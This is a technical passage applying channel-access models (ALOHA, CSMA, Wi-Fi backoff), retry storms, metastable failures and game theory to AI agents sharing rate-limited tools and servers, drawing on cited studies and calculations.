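Versions of CSMA differ in what a sharer does when it finds the channel busy. Under the *1-persistent* version, it keeps listening and sends as soon as the channel is free. This wastes little time, but two sharers waiting for the same transmission to end are certain to collide. Under the *non-persistent* version, a sharer stops listening for a random time, then checks again. The *p-persistent* version is a compromise in which the sharer keeps listening but, once the channel is free, sends with probability p in each short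 slot until it has sent or someone else has started.

The choice between 1-persistent and non-persistent CSMA matters even if signals arrive instantly. Throughput under 1-persistent CSMA then peaks at 0.54, because sharers that were waiting together still collide. Under non-persistent CSMA it is G/(1 + G), which approaches 1 as the load G grows. An agent that checks a busy tool many times a second and calls the moment it becomes free follows the 1-persistent rule. If other agents do the same, perfectly fresh information won't prevent collisions.

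### Fresh information and the ratio a

The benefit of sensing depends on the ratio *a*, the time a signal takes to reach the other sharers divided by the time a transmission lasts. An ALOHANET packet lasted 34 milliseconds, and a radio signal travels 300 kilometres in one millisecond, so *a* would be about 0.03 for two terminals 300 kilometres apart. A satellite in geostationary orbit takes about a quarter of a second to relay a signal, so *a* would be above 7 for the same packet, and a terminal would hear only transmissions that had ended long before.

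Leonard Kleinrock and Fouad Tobagi derived the throughput of non-persistent CSMA in 1975. Their unit of time is the length of one transmission, and G is the average number of checks per unit, including those that find the channel busy. When a sharer starts to send on a free channel, the others can't hear it for a time a, and any that check during that time will send too. The transmission succeeds if none does, which has probability e^(−aG).

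The channel stays busy for the transmission itself and for a further time a while the end of the signal travels. A collision lengthens this slightly, because the last packet involved started late. The channel is then idle until the next check, for 1/G on average. The whole cycle averages 1 + 2a + e^(−aG)/G, and dividing the chance of a success by this length gives the throughput S:

S = G·e^(−aG) / (G(1 + 2a) + e^(−aG))

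| a | Highest throughput | G at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.815 | 9.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.515 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

With a = 0.01, throughput can reach more than twice slotted ALOHA's maximum of 0.368. At that throughput, the sharers check about nine times per transmission and find the channel free only about one time in ten.

CSMA loses its advantage over slotted ALOHA when a reaches about 0.23, and over unslotted ALOHA at about 0.72. At a = 1, its throughput is below the 0.184 that terminals can reach without listening. Sharers acting on old information send into transmissions they can't hear yet and hold back for ones that have already ended.

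The length of the job matters as much as the delay. If a service completed calls ten times as fast but its status reports were no faster, *a* would be ten times as large, and sensing that used to help could become harmful.

### How Wi-Fi uses sensing

Wi-Fi combines sensing with a random countdown and exponential backoff. Bianchi (2000), in *Performance Analysis of the IEEE 802.11 Distributed Coordination Function*, describes the rule that each station, or Wi-Fi device, follows:

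1. A station with a new packet listens. If the channel stays idle for a short set interval, the station sends.
2. If the channel is busy, the station waits until it has been idle for that interval. It then draws a random whole number from 0 to W − 1, where W is the *contention window*.
3. The station counts down by one in each idle slot, which is just long enough to detect that another station has started to send. If one does, the countdown freezes, and it resumes from the same number once the channel is free again. At zero, the station sends.
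4. The receiver acknowledges the packet after a gap shorter than the interval in step 1, so no other station can get in first.
5. If no acknowledgement arrives, the station doubles W, up to a maximum, and draws again. After a success, W returns to its minimum.

After sending a packet, a station must also draw a number before it sends another, so it cannot hold the channel by sending packets back to back.

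Bianchi's model assumes that N stations always have a packet waiting. It has two unknowns, the request probability p and the chance q that an attempt collides (Bianchi writes τ and p for these). If W is the minimum window and can double m times, then

p = 2(1 − 2q) / [(1 − 2q)(W + 1) + qW(1 − (2q)^m)]

q = 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)

The first equation gives p, the rate at which a station sends when a fraction q of its attempts fail. With no failures, p is 2/(W + 1). It falls as q rises because stations draw from larger windows after collisions. The second equation gives q, the chance that at least one of the other N − 1 stations sends in the same slot. Only one pair of values for p and q satisfies both equations.

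For ten stations with W = 32 and m = 5, the solution is p = 0.037 and q = 0.29. About 68% of slots are empty, 26% carry a successful packet and 5% contain a collision. Slotted ALOHA with ten sharers succeeds in more slots, up to 39%, but Wi-Fi's slots vary in length. In Bianchi's main example, an empty slot lasts 50 microseconds and the data in one packet takes 164 times as long. Empty slots therefore take up only about 1% of the time, collisions 16% and successful packets 83%.

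Because empty slots waste so little time in CSMA, stations can send much less often than in slotted ALOHA, where an empty slot wastes as much time as a collision and the best p is 1/N. If a collision lasts as long as T empty slots, Bianchi's approximation for the best p is 1/(N√(T/2)). For the ten stations this is about 0.011, and successful packets would then take up 90% of the time. Wi-Fi falls short of this because the standard fixes the window sizes regardless of the number of stations.

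Agents would gain in the same way only if checking used few resources. If each check of a tool's status counts as a request against a rate limit, frequent checks use up the capacity that the agents are trying to share.

The model's main approximation is that every attempt has the same chance of colliding, regardless of earlier failures. Its results still differ from those of a detailed simulation by well below 1%, even for two or three stations. *Saturation Throughput* (2010) extends the first equation to stations that give up after a set number of attempts and to channels where fading signals cause errors.

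Bianchi also simulated 20 stations whose demand rose slowly. Throughput rose with demand until it reached about 0.74, then dropped to 0.68 and stayed there while queues built up. A service that behaved like Wi-Fi would therefore lose less than a tenth of its peak throughput to excess demand, whereas throughput on an ALOHA channel with a fixed p can fall almost to zero.

### Hidden terminals

Sensing fails if a sharer can't hear the one it would collide with. Two terminals on opposite sides of a hill may both reach a receiver at the top but not each other. Tobagi and Kleinrock (1975), in *Packet Switching in Radio Channels*, called this the hidden-terminal problem and stressed how heavily CSMA depends on terminals hearing one another. If none could, CSMA would be the same as unslotted ALOHA. Their solution was a *busy tone*, which the central station broadcasts on a separate channel whenever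 it is receiving a packet. Every terminal can hear the central station, so they all know when to wait.

Wi-Fi has an optional remedy. A station first sends a short *request to send*, and the receiver replies with a *clear to send*. Both messages contain the length of the coming packet, so a station that hears either one can stay silent until the packet has been sent. Collisions also waste less time, because only the short requests collide. Bianchi found that with this exchange and the standard window sizes, throughput hardly depends on the number of stations.

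Agents that reach a service through different gateways are, by analogy, hidden terminals. A *gateway* is a program that forwards requests for a group of agents. It can count its own agents' calls but not those that go through other gateways, so two gateways may both find a tool free and send it a batch of calls at the same moment. The analogy suggests a remedy like the busy tone. The service is in the best position to report the load because it receives everyone's calls.

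### What an agent can check

An agent can't listen for a carrier, but it may have other signs of congestion. Many services attach a header to each response with the number of requests the account has left in the current period, and the proxy that Agyemang and colleagues built pauses agents when this number runs low. The agent gets a new number only with each response, so if it works for a minute between calls and other agents use the same account, it may be acting on minute-old information. The header also doesn't count other accounts' requests, so their agents are hidden terminals too, even if they are about to overload the same machines.

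A queue length is closer to carrier sensing, because it reflects all the requests waiting at a server. A status page, where a service announces faults, may lag by several minutes. That is too slow to prevent a clash between two short calls, but fast enough to be useful in an outage that lasts all afternoon.

Up-to-date information helps little if it measures the wrong thing. *XWind* (2026) presents a router that divides language-model requests among computing sites at renewable-energy farms. In one test, a site lost half its power partway through. When the router kept sending each site a fixed share, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 546 seconds. Adjusting the shares to the number of GPUs running at each site reduced this only to 443 seconds, because a site with many active GPUs can still have a long queue. Adjusting them to a combination of GPU numbers, clock speeds and recent response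 times reduced it 69-fold.

### A long call and a short one

Suppose a model call takes 30 seconds and the agents' information about the service is 0.1 seconds old. Then a is about 0.003, and the CSMA formula gives a peak throughput of 0.89. If nine other agents each start a call once a minute on average, there is about a 1.5% chance that one of them starts within a given 0.1 seconds. Agents waiting for the same call to end would still need to spread out their next attempts.

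Suppose a tool call takes half a second and the tool's status refreshes every five seconds. Just before a refresh, the information is ten call lengths old. With a = 10, the formula's peak is 0.018, a tenth of unslotted ALOHA's. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes a constant delay, whereas the age of the status varies between zero and five seconds.

Ten agents sharing the tool would have problems whether it was idle or busy when its status refreshed. If it is idle, the status shows "free" for the next five seconds, and all the agents with work to do call the tool together. If it is in the middle of a call, they all wait five seconds, and with nothing else in the queue, the tool is idle for at least 90% of that time.

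If the tool queued the calls instead of losing them to collisions, it would complete all ten in five seconds, although the last one would wait 4.5 seconds to start. Both cases are calculations from the radio model, not measurements of real agents.

### Herds

Load-balancing simulations come closer to the second case because their requests queue instead of colliding. In *How Useful is Old Information?*, Mitzenmacher studied tasks that choose among 100 servers using a bulletin board of queue lengths. The board is refreshed every *T* units of time, and a task takes one unit on average, so *T* is the counterpart of *a*.

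With current information, joining the shortest queue was the best of the strategies tested. When demand was 90% of capacity, even a small T made it worse than picking a server at random, because all the tasks that arrived between two refreshes went to the few servers that appeared to be empty. Mitzenmacher calls this *herd behavior* and compares it to a supermarket announcing that aisle 7 is open, after which aisle 7 soon has the longest line. Engineers had seen the same thing in a real system, TranSend, where queue lengths swung rapidly up and down. Brooker (2012), drawing on this research, warns engineers against letting each client work from cached load data.

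Tasks did better when they used less of the information on the board. Joining the shorter of two randomly chosen queues worked well over a wide range of T, but choosing a queue purely at random worked better once T was large enough.

In *Balanced allocation*, Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal (2026) ran similar simulations with 1,000 servers at 95% load. Each job joined the shortest of a few randomly chosen queues. The table gives the average number of jobs per queue, with the age of the information converted into multiples of the average job length.

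| Queues compared | Current information | About 1 job length old | About 5 job lengths old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 18.75 | 19.11 | 18.87 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 3.84 | 5.88 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 3.40 | 7.42 |

Comparing more queues helps when the information is current but hurts when it is five job lengths old, because a job is then more likely to pick a server that used to be empty and that other jobs have since picked too. Individual queues repeatedly filled quickly and then drained slowly.

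Even so, comparing two to four queues was far better than random choice at every age in the table. This differs from the radio model, in which sensing is worse than not sensing once a reaches 1. Old information can still steer jobs away from the longest queues, and a badly placed job has to wait but isn't destroyed.

In some systems a bad choice does even less harm. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) describes machines that forward requests to whichever peer seems to have already stored part of the necessary computation. Their information about one another can be out of date by one broadcast interval. The design tolerates this because, at worst, a peer has to repeat some work.

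Mitzenmacher found two more ways to break up a herd. One was to vary the age of the information at random, so that tasks arriving together no longer used the same information about the queues. When the age averaged T but varied widely, even joining the shortest queue worked very well, partly because some tasks then had almost current information. For the ten agents, this would mean refreshing each one's copy of the tool's status at a different time. The other was to have each task add itself to the board as soon as it chose a server, so that the next task's choice could account for it. TranSend's engineers used essentially this solution.

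### Claiming instead of checking

Adding oneself to the board narrows the gap between checking and acting, and a lock file can close it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler without a central scheduler. To claim a task, an agent used git, a system that tracks changes to code, to add a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to pick another.

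Such a claim must be *atomic*, meaning that checking whether the task is free and taking it are a single step. Any atomic claim will do, according to course slides from UT Austin. Their example is the command that creates a folder, which fails if the folder already exists. An agent that checked for a lock file and then wrote its own in a separate step would be doing carrier sensing again, with *a* equal to the time between the two steps divided by the length of the task.

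Locks cause problems when agents forget to release them, as happened at Cursor. They also help only if an agent that finds a task locked has other work to choose. When Carlini's agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which was in effect one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them working in parallel again by using a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' own compiler. Different agents then hit different bugs, much as Wi-Fi stations that draw different random numbers send at different times.

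## What happens to excess requests at a server

Slotted ALOHA loses every request in an overloaded slot, but an overloaded server rarely loses them all. If ten agents at once call a tool that can handle one call at a time, it usually still handles one, and what happens to the other nine depends on the tool's design.

### Four kinds of resource

Shared resources differ in what an overload does to the requests:

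- On a plain radio channel, overlapping requests all fail.
- A *refusing server* serves C requests and turns the rest away at once. A rate-limited API does this when it returns error 429.
- A *queueing server* also serves C requests but keeps the rest in line.
- A *slowing server* starts on all the requests together and divides its processing power among them, so each takes longer.

Many services combine these, for example by queueing requests until the queue is full and then refusing more.

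Suppose again that ten agents have calls waiting for a tool with a capacity of 1. If the tool is a refusing server, it completes a call in every slot where at least one agent calls, so its throughput is 1 − (1 − p)^10. The table compares this with the ALOHA formula.

| p | Offered load G | Throughput, radio channel | Throughput, refusing server | Attempts per success, refusing server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
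| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.315 | 0.401 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.387 | 0.651 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.268 | 0.893 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.0098 | 0.999 | 5.0 |

At p = 0.5, the radio channel completes about one call per hundred slots, while the server that refuses excess calls fails to complete a call in one slot in a thousand. A larger capacity changes this pattern little. A server that could handle four calls per slot would complete 3.76 per slot on average at p = 0.5.

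A server that queues excess requests does as well, and agents don't have to retry. If ten agents always have another call ready, the server is busy in every slot and each agent gets an answer about every ten slots. A server that works on all the calls at once, slowing each one, gives the same result if switching between calls adds no overhead, since ten calls that start together all finish after ten slots.

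On all three servers, throughput rises with demand and then levels off, so the ALOHA curve, which falls towards zero past its peak, doesn't apply to servers by default. The best request probability doesn't carry over either. At p = 0.1, which is best on the radio channel, the refusing server is idle in 35% of slots, and its throughput would be highest if every agent called in every slot. Any reason for agents to hold back has to come from the harm that refusals and delays cause.

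### Capture on radio channels

Even on a radio channel, one transmission can sometimes get through an overload. In an effect called *capture*, a receiver decodes the strongest of several overlapping signals and treats the others as noise. Roberts relied on this effect when he estimated that a good FM receiver could raise throughput from about 35% to 60%.

A receiver that always captured one signal would have the same throughput as a refusing server with a capacity of 1. If the receiver captured a signal in only half of all collisions, ten senders at p = 0.5 would still reach a throughput of 0.50, compared with 0.0098 without capture. Real receivers would do worse, because the strongest signal is harder to pick out when several others overlap it.

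Capture favours the terminals nearest the receiver, which win most of their collisions because their signals are stronger. A rate-limited service instead accepts requests by arrival time, so those that arrive just after the quota renews get through.

### Refusals that use up capacity

The calculation for the refusing server treated refusals as free. In practice, a server has to read each request, check who sent it and reply. Suppose that serving a request takes one unit of work, refusing one takes r units, and the server can do one unit per slot. If G requests arrive per slot, with G at least 1, and the server answers them all, its throughput S satisfies S + r(G − S) = 1, so

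S = (1 − rG) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.1, throughput is 0.89 at G = 2, 0.56 at G = 5 and zero at G = 10, where the server spends all its time refusing requests. This curve falls more slowly than ALOHA's.

Rate limits can produce a much steeper fall. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025), in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, note that most services count refused requests against the quota to deter misuse, and give OpenAI as an example. Such a service might allow 60 requests in any 60 seconds. If the agents together send 59 requests a minute, every request gets through. If they send a steady 120 a minute, the service accepts the first 60 and then refuses everything, because the previous 60 seconds always contain at least 60 attempts. A service that reset its count at the start of each minute would keep accepting 60 a minute under the same load. An agent's developer may not know which of these rules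 applies.

Bugs can also reduce capacity. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes one in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to many model providers. The gateway counted the requests in progress on each API key and refused new ones once the count reached a limit. When a provider timed out or returned a server error, some of the gateway's code did not lower the count. Each such failure permanently reduced C by one, until the gateway refused every request on that key even though none was running.

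### Servers that slow down

A server can lose throughput to excess demand without refusing or dropping anything. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied large batches of agents that shared GPU servers in *CONCUR*. Such a server keeps intermediate results in GPU memory, in the *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to process an agent's whole history again at each step. The history grows with every step, so the memory eventually fills up. The server then deletes the least recently used results, which tend to belong to agents waiting for a tool. When one of those agents resumes, the server has to recompute that agent's results and may delete another agent's to make room.

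In a trace of agents running on the model DeepSeek-V3, the server at first found nearly 90% of the results it needed in memory. That share then fell sharply and stayed low for more than 90% of the run, even though the memory was almost full throughout. Recomputing results took 49% of the total time. While the share was low, adding agents reduced total throughput.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues adapt congestion control from TCP, the protocol that regulates most internet traffic. Their controller admits a few more agents at a time while the cache is working well, and cuts the number sharply when it isn't. It holds back whole agents instead of single requests, so that running agents can keep their stored results. This raised throughput by a factor of up to 4.09 on the model Qwen3-32B and up to 1.90 on DeepSeek-V3.

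Those are the best results from batch jobs in which one operator controlled every agent. Still, throughput fell once the number of active agents passed an optimum, much as it does on a radio channel. The 1/N rule doesn't give that optimum, which depends on how much memory each agent's history takes up and changes as the histories grow.

### Agents that fail partway through a task

Counting completed calls can hide a fall in completed tasks. If each call fails with probability f and an agent gives up at its first failure, it finishes a task of m calls with probability (1 − f)^m. If f is 5%, only 36% of 20-call tasks would finish. The server would still have done the work for any calls completed before the failure in the other 64%.

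Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind, their scheduling proxy, after losing three of 11 real coding agents in this way. That incident is weak evidence about rate limits, because none of the errors was a 429 and all 11 agents reached the API through a single network proxy, which may have been the bottleneck.

Their main evidence comes from simulations in which agents each made a series of calls to a mock server with a limit on requests per minute. An agent's run ended at the first error it could not recover from. In some tests, the server also returned random errors.

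| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that died, direct access | Agents that died, with HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |

In a further test, with ten agents and sudden delays at the server, all the agents died without HiveMind and none with it.

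With direct access, the number of completed tasks rises to five and then drops to zero at ten agents, a steeper fall than ALOHA's. Most of the drop comes from the rule that an agent fails at its first error. The mock server could still serve 50 calls a minute, but no agent got all the calls it needed. Many real agents retry after a 429 error, so their failure rate would probably be much lower.

The researchers also switched off parts of HiveMind one at a time in the 11-agent test. Without its automatic retries, seven agents died. With only the cap on simultaneous requests left on, nine died, although the researchers had expected the cap alone to be enough. When they removed other single parts, at most one agent died. That difference is too small to mean much, because the complete system lost two of the 11 agents in the main test and none in this one.

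Ten agents all failed at the mock rate-limited server, but the same number succeeded at two real servers running models on a local machine. Both real servers queue requests internally, so the agents waited instead of failing. Each agent made three calls, and none failed with or without HiveMind. An earlier run had lost one agent to a dropped connection, which the researchers fixed by adding that error to the list that HiveMind retries.

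### Retry storms and jitter

Retries can also cause or prolong an overload, called a *retry storm*. This can happen when many agents' requests fail together and the agents all retry after the same fixed wait.

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested whether conversations survive a switch from one model provider to another by making the first provider fail while 100 conversations were running. The replacement was a free version of Google's Gemini, which allowed 15 requests a minute. It accepted a handful and refused the rest, which were all retried together after exactly two seconds. A hundred requests every two seconds is 3,000 a minute, 200 times the quota. The gateway eventually ran out of network connections and crashed, and no conversation survived the switch.

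Pandey and Singh then replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and jitter. Before retry n, counting from zero, a request waited 2^n seconds plus a random fraction of a second, up to 30 seconds. The full test of 750 switches between providers ran without a dropped connection. They concluded that backoff with jitter is "necessary and sufficient" to prevent such storms.

Their test doesn't establish this, because the successful run also switched the replacement provider from one that allowed 15 requests a minute to Anthropic. At that limit, 100 requests would take about six minutes even with perfect timing. The test program allowed five attempts per request, with waits between them totaling little more than half a minute at most, so most requests would have run out of attempts.

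*Failure Atlas* contains somewhat better evidence. It describes a storm in which 100 agents retried every second after a brief server error, and 25% of requests failed permanently. Pandey and Singh then reproduced the problem with 100 simulated agents and a mock provider. Against this provider, fixed waits failed and exponential backoff with jitter succeeded. Backoff with jitter both lengthened and randomised the waits, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

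The amount of jitter also matters. If 100 agents fail together and each waits 16 seconds plus a random extra delay of up to one second, they return within one second of each other. If each picks a random wait between zero and 16 seconds, about six return per second. The second method is close to Lam's rule of widening the resend window after each collision.

### More attempts, same throughput

Jitter spreads out attempts but doesn't add capacity. *RetryGuard* (Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues, 2025) models a server that receives more new requests than it can handle for minutes at a time. Suppose new requests arrive at twice the server's capacity and each can be attempted up to k times. The server can serve only half of them, so half must fail for good, whatever k is. If a share q of all attempts fails, a request fails for good with probability q^k. Setting q^k equal to 1/2 gives q, which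 determines the total load.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Attempts refused | Load, as a multiple of capacity | Requests that fail for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 79% | 4.8 | 50% |
| 5 | 87% | 7.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 93% | 14.9 | 50% |

Measurements on Amazon's cloud service fit this pattern. The researchers sent a surge of requests to a program that wrote to a database. The program could add capacity almost instantly, but the database took many minutes. With the default retry rule in Amazon's Python library, the program made 2.09 retries per request, and 19.8% of requests were unsuccessful. With RetryGuard, which turns retries off when the failure rate stays high, it made 0.05 retries per request, and 18.8% were unsuccessful. Computing charges were about ten times as high under the default rule as with RetryGuard.

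So the extra retries wasted money but barely changed throughput, as the simple model of a server that refuses excess requests predicts. Turning retries off too readily also causes problems, because retries are useful against brief, random failures. When the researchers shortened RetryGuard's reaction time, the share of requests rejected at normal load rose from 1.0% to 5.3%.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed requests. Suppose an agent's code attempts a call up to three times, a library attempts each of those calls up to three times, and a gateway attempts each of the library's requests up to three times. The service can then receive 27 requests for one failing call, even though the agent's developer set a limit of three attempts.

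Tavori and colleagues also tested an application made of four connected services, with up to five retries between them. After a surge in demand, one service was slow to expand, and retries from the service that depended on it piled up. Without RetryGuard, the application peaked at 616 running copies of its services, compared with 209 with RetryGuard, and rejected 5% of requests rather than 4%. RetryGuard needed to turn off retries only for the slow service.

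### Overloads that outlast their cause

A brief overload can become permanent if it causes enough retries. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern a *metastable failure*. A trigger, such as a surge in demand, starts the failure, and a feedback loop keeps it going after the trigger has passed.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a server that handles three requests per round and has a queue that holds up to ten. Whenever more than four requests are waiting, clients send up to three extra copies per round. After a spike of eight requests, the queue drains and the copies stop, but after a spike of ten, the queue settles at seven. The server then clears three requests each round while three more copies arrive, and this continues forever even if nobody sends a new request.

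The server in this example processes only copies, so its *goodput*, the rate of useful work, is zero. Its throughput stays at the maximum of three per round, so an operator who watched only the number of requests served would not notice the problem.

The same thing can happen in real software. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) ran a database on three servers at about 6,200 successful requests per second. Clients gave up on a request after three seconds and retried it up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power by 80% for ten seconds. Attempts rose to about 20,000 per second and successes fell to about 600. The database had not recovered when the test ended, several minutes after the main server regained full power.

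It did recover when the cut lasted nine seconds instead of ten, when the cut was 78% instead of 80%, or when demand was about 30% lower. Such small differences make these failures hard to predict from past experience.

Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted over three days. Because the researchers were looking for metastable failures, often in reports with few details, the survey can't show how common they are among outages in general. But at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade were metastable failures.

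The survey paper also derives a safe level of demand. If retries can multiply the work by at most w, and nothing else reduces the server's capacity, the server will recover by itself as long as normal demand is below 1/w of capacity. With two retries per request, w is 3, so an operator would have to leave two thirds of the capacity unused to guarantee recovery. With unlimited retries, no level of demand guarantees recovery.

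These failures closely resemble the bad regime that Kleinrock and Lam found on ALOHA channels. Collisions sustain that regime on the radio channel, while duplicate requests sustain it at a server. Brooker criticised Bronson and colleagues for overstating how new the idea was, since researchers in fields such as control engineering and operations research already knew of similar problems. Packet radio is another precedent.

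Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step, with normal demand of 30. Clients repeated any unanswered request every four steps, without limit. The server recovered from a small surge but not from a larger one, which a rough calculation can explain. The server takes four steps to clear a queue of 140 requests. Once the queue is longer than that, clients start to repeat new requests before the server reaches them, and demand rises from 30 to at least 60 per step.

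Exponential backoff prevented the failure. Having the server put retries in a separate queue and serve first attempts before them also prevented it, without the extra delay that backoff causes. The server's owner can make this change alone, which is useful when the agents belong to many different developers.

An operator can also look in advance for the conditions that make a particular service vulnerable to metastable failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict those conditions.

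### Central retries or jitter for each agent

Agyemang and colleagues argue that a central proxy should manage agents' retries so that they don't all arrive together. Pandey and Singh's tests with jitter suggest that agents can keep their retries from coinciding without a proxy.

HiveMind's experiments compare central retries with no retries at all. They include no test in which each agent used jittered backoff on its own, so they don't show whether central retries work better than that. HiveMind's central retries also use exponential backoff with jitter, so separate agents might get part of the same benefit.

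Farkiani and colleagues came closer to the missing test, although their clients were simple programs, not AI agents. Up to 100 independent clients shared a quota of 500 requests in five minutes. Some used ordinary jittered backoff, choosing a random wait from a range that doubled after each failure up to about 30 seconds. Others raised their sending rate after a success and halved it after a refusal. In another version, clients also received reports of how many others were being refused.

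Jittered backoff got all the requests through sooner than the other methods, but with many more refusals. With 800 requests, the adaptive clients received 70% to 97% fewer refusals but took 12% to 28% longer to finish. The clients therefore didn't need a central scheduler to avoid a lasting retry storm. However, they had an easier task than ten agents that all fail at once, because they started at different times and their requests arrived over several minutes.

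The quota in that test refilled at a fixed rate, and refused requests did not count against it. At a service that does count them, the backoff clients would have used some of their quota on refusals, and the adaptive clients might have finished first.

Tavori and colleagues are more sceptical of jitter. In their simulations of long overloads, backoff and jitter only spread useless retries over a longer time. This is consistent with the other results because the overloads differ. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulation, normal demand was below capacity, so slowing the retries gave the server time to catch up. Farkiani and colleagues' clients had a limited number of requests and could wait as long as necessary. In the overloads that Tavori and colleagues studied, new requests alone exceeded capacity, so no retry rule could have served them all.

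A central proxy can't serve every request during an overload, but it can choose which agents to delay. HiveMind lets an operator give some tasks priority, so that less important ones are delayed first. When agents retry separately, the delays fall at random, and an agent near the end of a long task is as likely to lose its next call as one that has just started.

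## Whether the sharers follow the rule

Backoff and jitter help only if agents use them, and a developer who wants fast answers may see no reason to hold back.

Suppose ten agents share a tool that behaves like a radio channel, and nine of them call with probability 0.1 in each slot, the value that maximizes total throughput when all ten use it. If the tenth does the same, it completes a call in 3.9% of slots. If it calls in every slot instead, it succeeds whenever the other nine are silent, which is 38.7% of the time. Total throughput is 0.387 calls per slot in both cases, but in the second case the tenth agent gets all of it, because it collides with every call the others make. An operator who measured only total throughput would not detect the change. If a second agent also called in every slot, no calls would get through.

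### The random-access game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Selfish Transmitters Sharing a Common Channel* (Inaltekin, Chiang and colleagues, 2008) treats each slot as a game in which every sharer either sends or stays silent. A sharer scores 1 for sending alone, 0 for staying silent and −c for a collision, where c is the *cost of failure*. For a radio transmitter, c might be the battery power wasted on a lost packet. For an AI agent, it might be the money, tokens or time lost on a failed call, divided by the value of a completed one.

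If all N sharers send with probability p, one that sends succeeds with probability s = (1 − p)^(N−1). Sending is then worth s − c(1 − s) on average. If this were above 0, each sharer would do better by always sending, and if it were below 0, by never sending. They can all choose at random only if it is exactly 0, which requires

(1 − p)^(N−1) = c/(1 + c)

The table gives the result for ten sharers.

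| Cost of failure c | p | Offered load G | Throughput | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.096 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 0.74 | 0.371 | 2 |
| 0.63 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.387 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 2.3 | 0.213 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 4.0 | 0.040 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 0.536 | 5.4 | 0.005 | 1,001 |

When the penalty for failure, c, is 0.63, selfish sharers happen to choose the best p. A higher penalty makes them too cautious, so they leave slots empty, and a lower one makes them collide too often. As c approaches 0, p approaches 1 and throughput falls toward 0.

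In this equilibrium, every sharer earns 0 on average, the same as if it never sent. At c = 0.1, for example, each success comes with ten failures, on which the sharer loses a total of 1. If all ten sharers used p = 0.1 instead, each would earn 0.033 per slot, but any one of them could then earn ten times as much by sending all the time.

### One sender and nine that give up

The game also has very unequal equilibria. If one sharer sends in every slot and the rest stay silent, the sender can't do better, and any other sharer that tried to send would only collide and lose c. Any of the N sharers could be the sender in this monopoly outcome.

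It is also an equilibrium for any group of two or more sharers to use the formula above, with the group's size in place of N, while everyone else stays silent. Ten sharers with the same penalty for failure therefore have 1,023 equilibria, one for each possible group of active sharers, including groups of one.

*CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) compares the game between two sharers to "chicken", in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The definition of an equilibrium doesn't determine which driver swerves.

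The equal equilibrium is also fragile. If one sharer sends slightly more often than the formula prescribes, the others' chance of success falls below the break-even point, so they do better by staying silent. Sharers that adjust by trial and error can therefore drift towards a monopoly.

When a failed transmission carries no penalty, even a monopoly may not last, because the silent users lose nothing by sending. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) proves that the equilibria are then exactly the cases in which at least one user always sends. In these equilibria, at most one user gets anything through, and nobody does if two or more always send.

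### Selfish users of ALOHA

The basic game has a fixed number of sharers. In *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, MacKenzie and Wicker let new users keep arriving, each with one packet to send. Every user knows how many others are waiting and chooses a sending probability for each possible number. Each transmission lowers the user's utility by k, whether it succeeds or fails.

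The backlog does not keep growing as long as fewer than −k ln k packets arrive per slot. At k = 1/e, this limit is 1/e, the same as for users who obey the best common rule. A user then gains 1 − k from a success and loses k from a failure, so the equivalent value of c is k/(1 − k), or about 0.58. At k = 0.01, the limit is only 0.046.

Selfish users can keep a channel stable where every backoff protocol fails, because they know how many others are waiting. MacKenzie and Wicker warn that their result may not hold for users with less information.

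Altman, El Azouzi and Jiménez (2004), in *Slotted Aloha as a game with partial information*, studied users who don't know how many packets others have waiting. They also found that a suitable penalty for retransmissions could raise the throughput of selfish users to the best that cooperating users could achieve. *A Game-Theoretic Perspective for Efficient Modern Random Access* (2024) instead adjusts the reward for success, in a newer form of ALOHA where users send several copies of each packet. With two users, the right rewards produce an equilibrium with the highest possible throughput.

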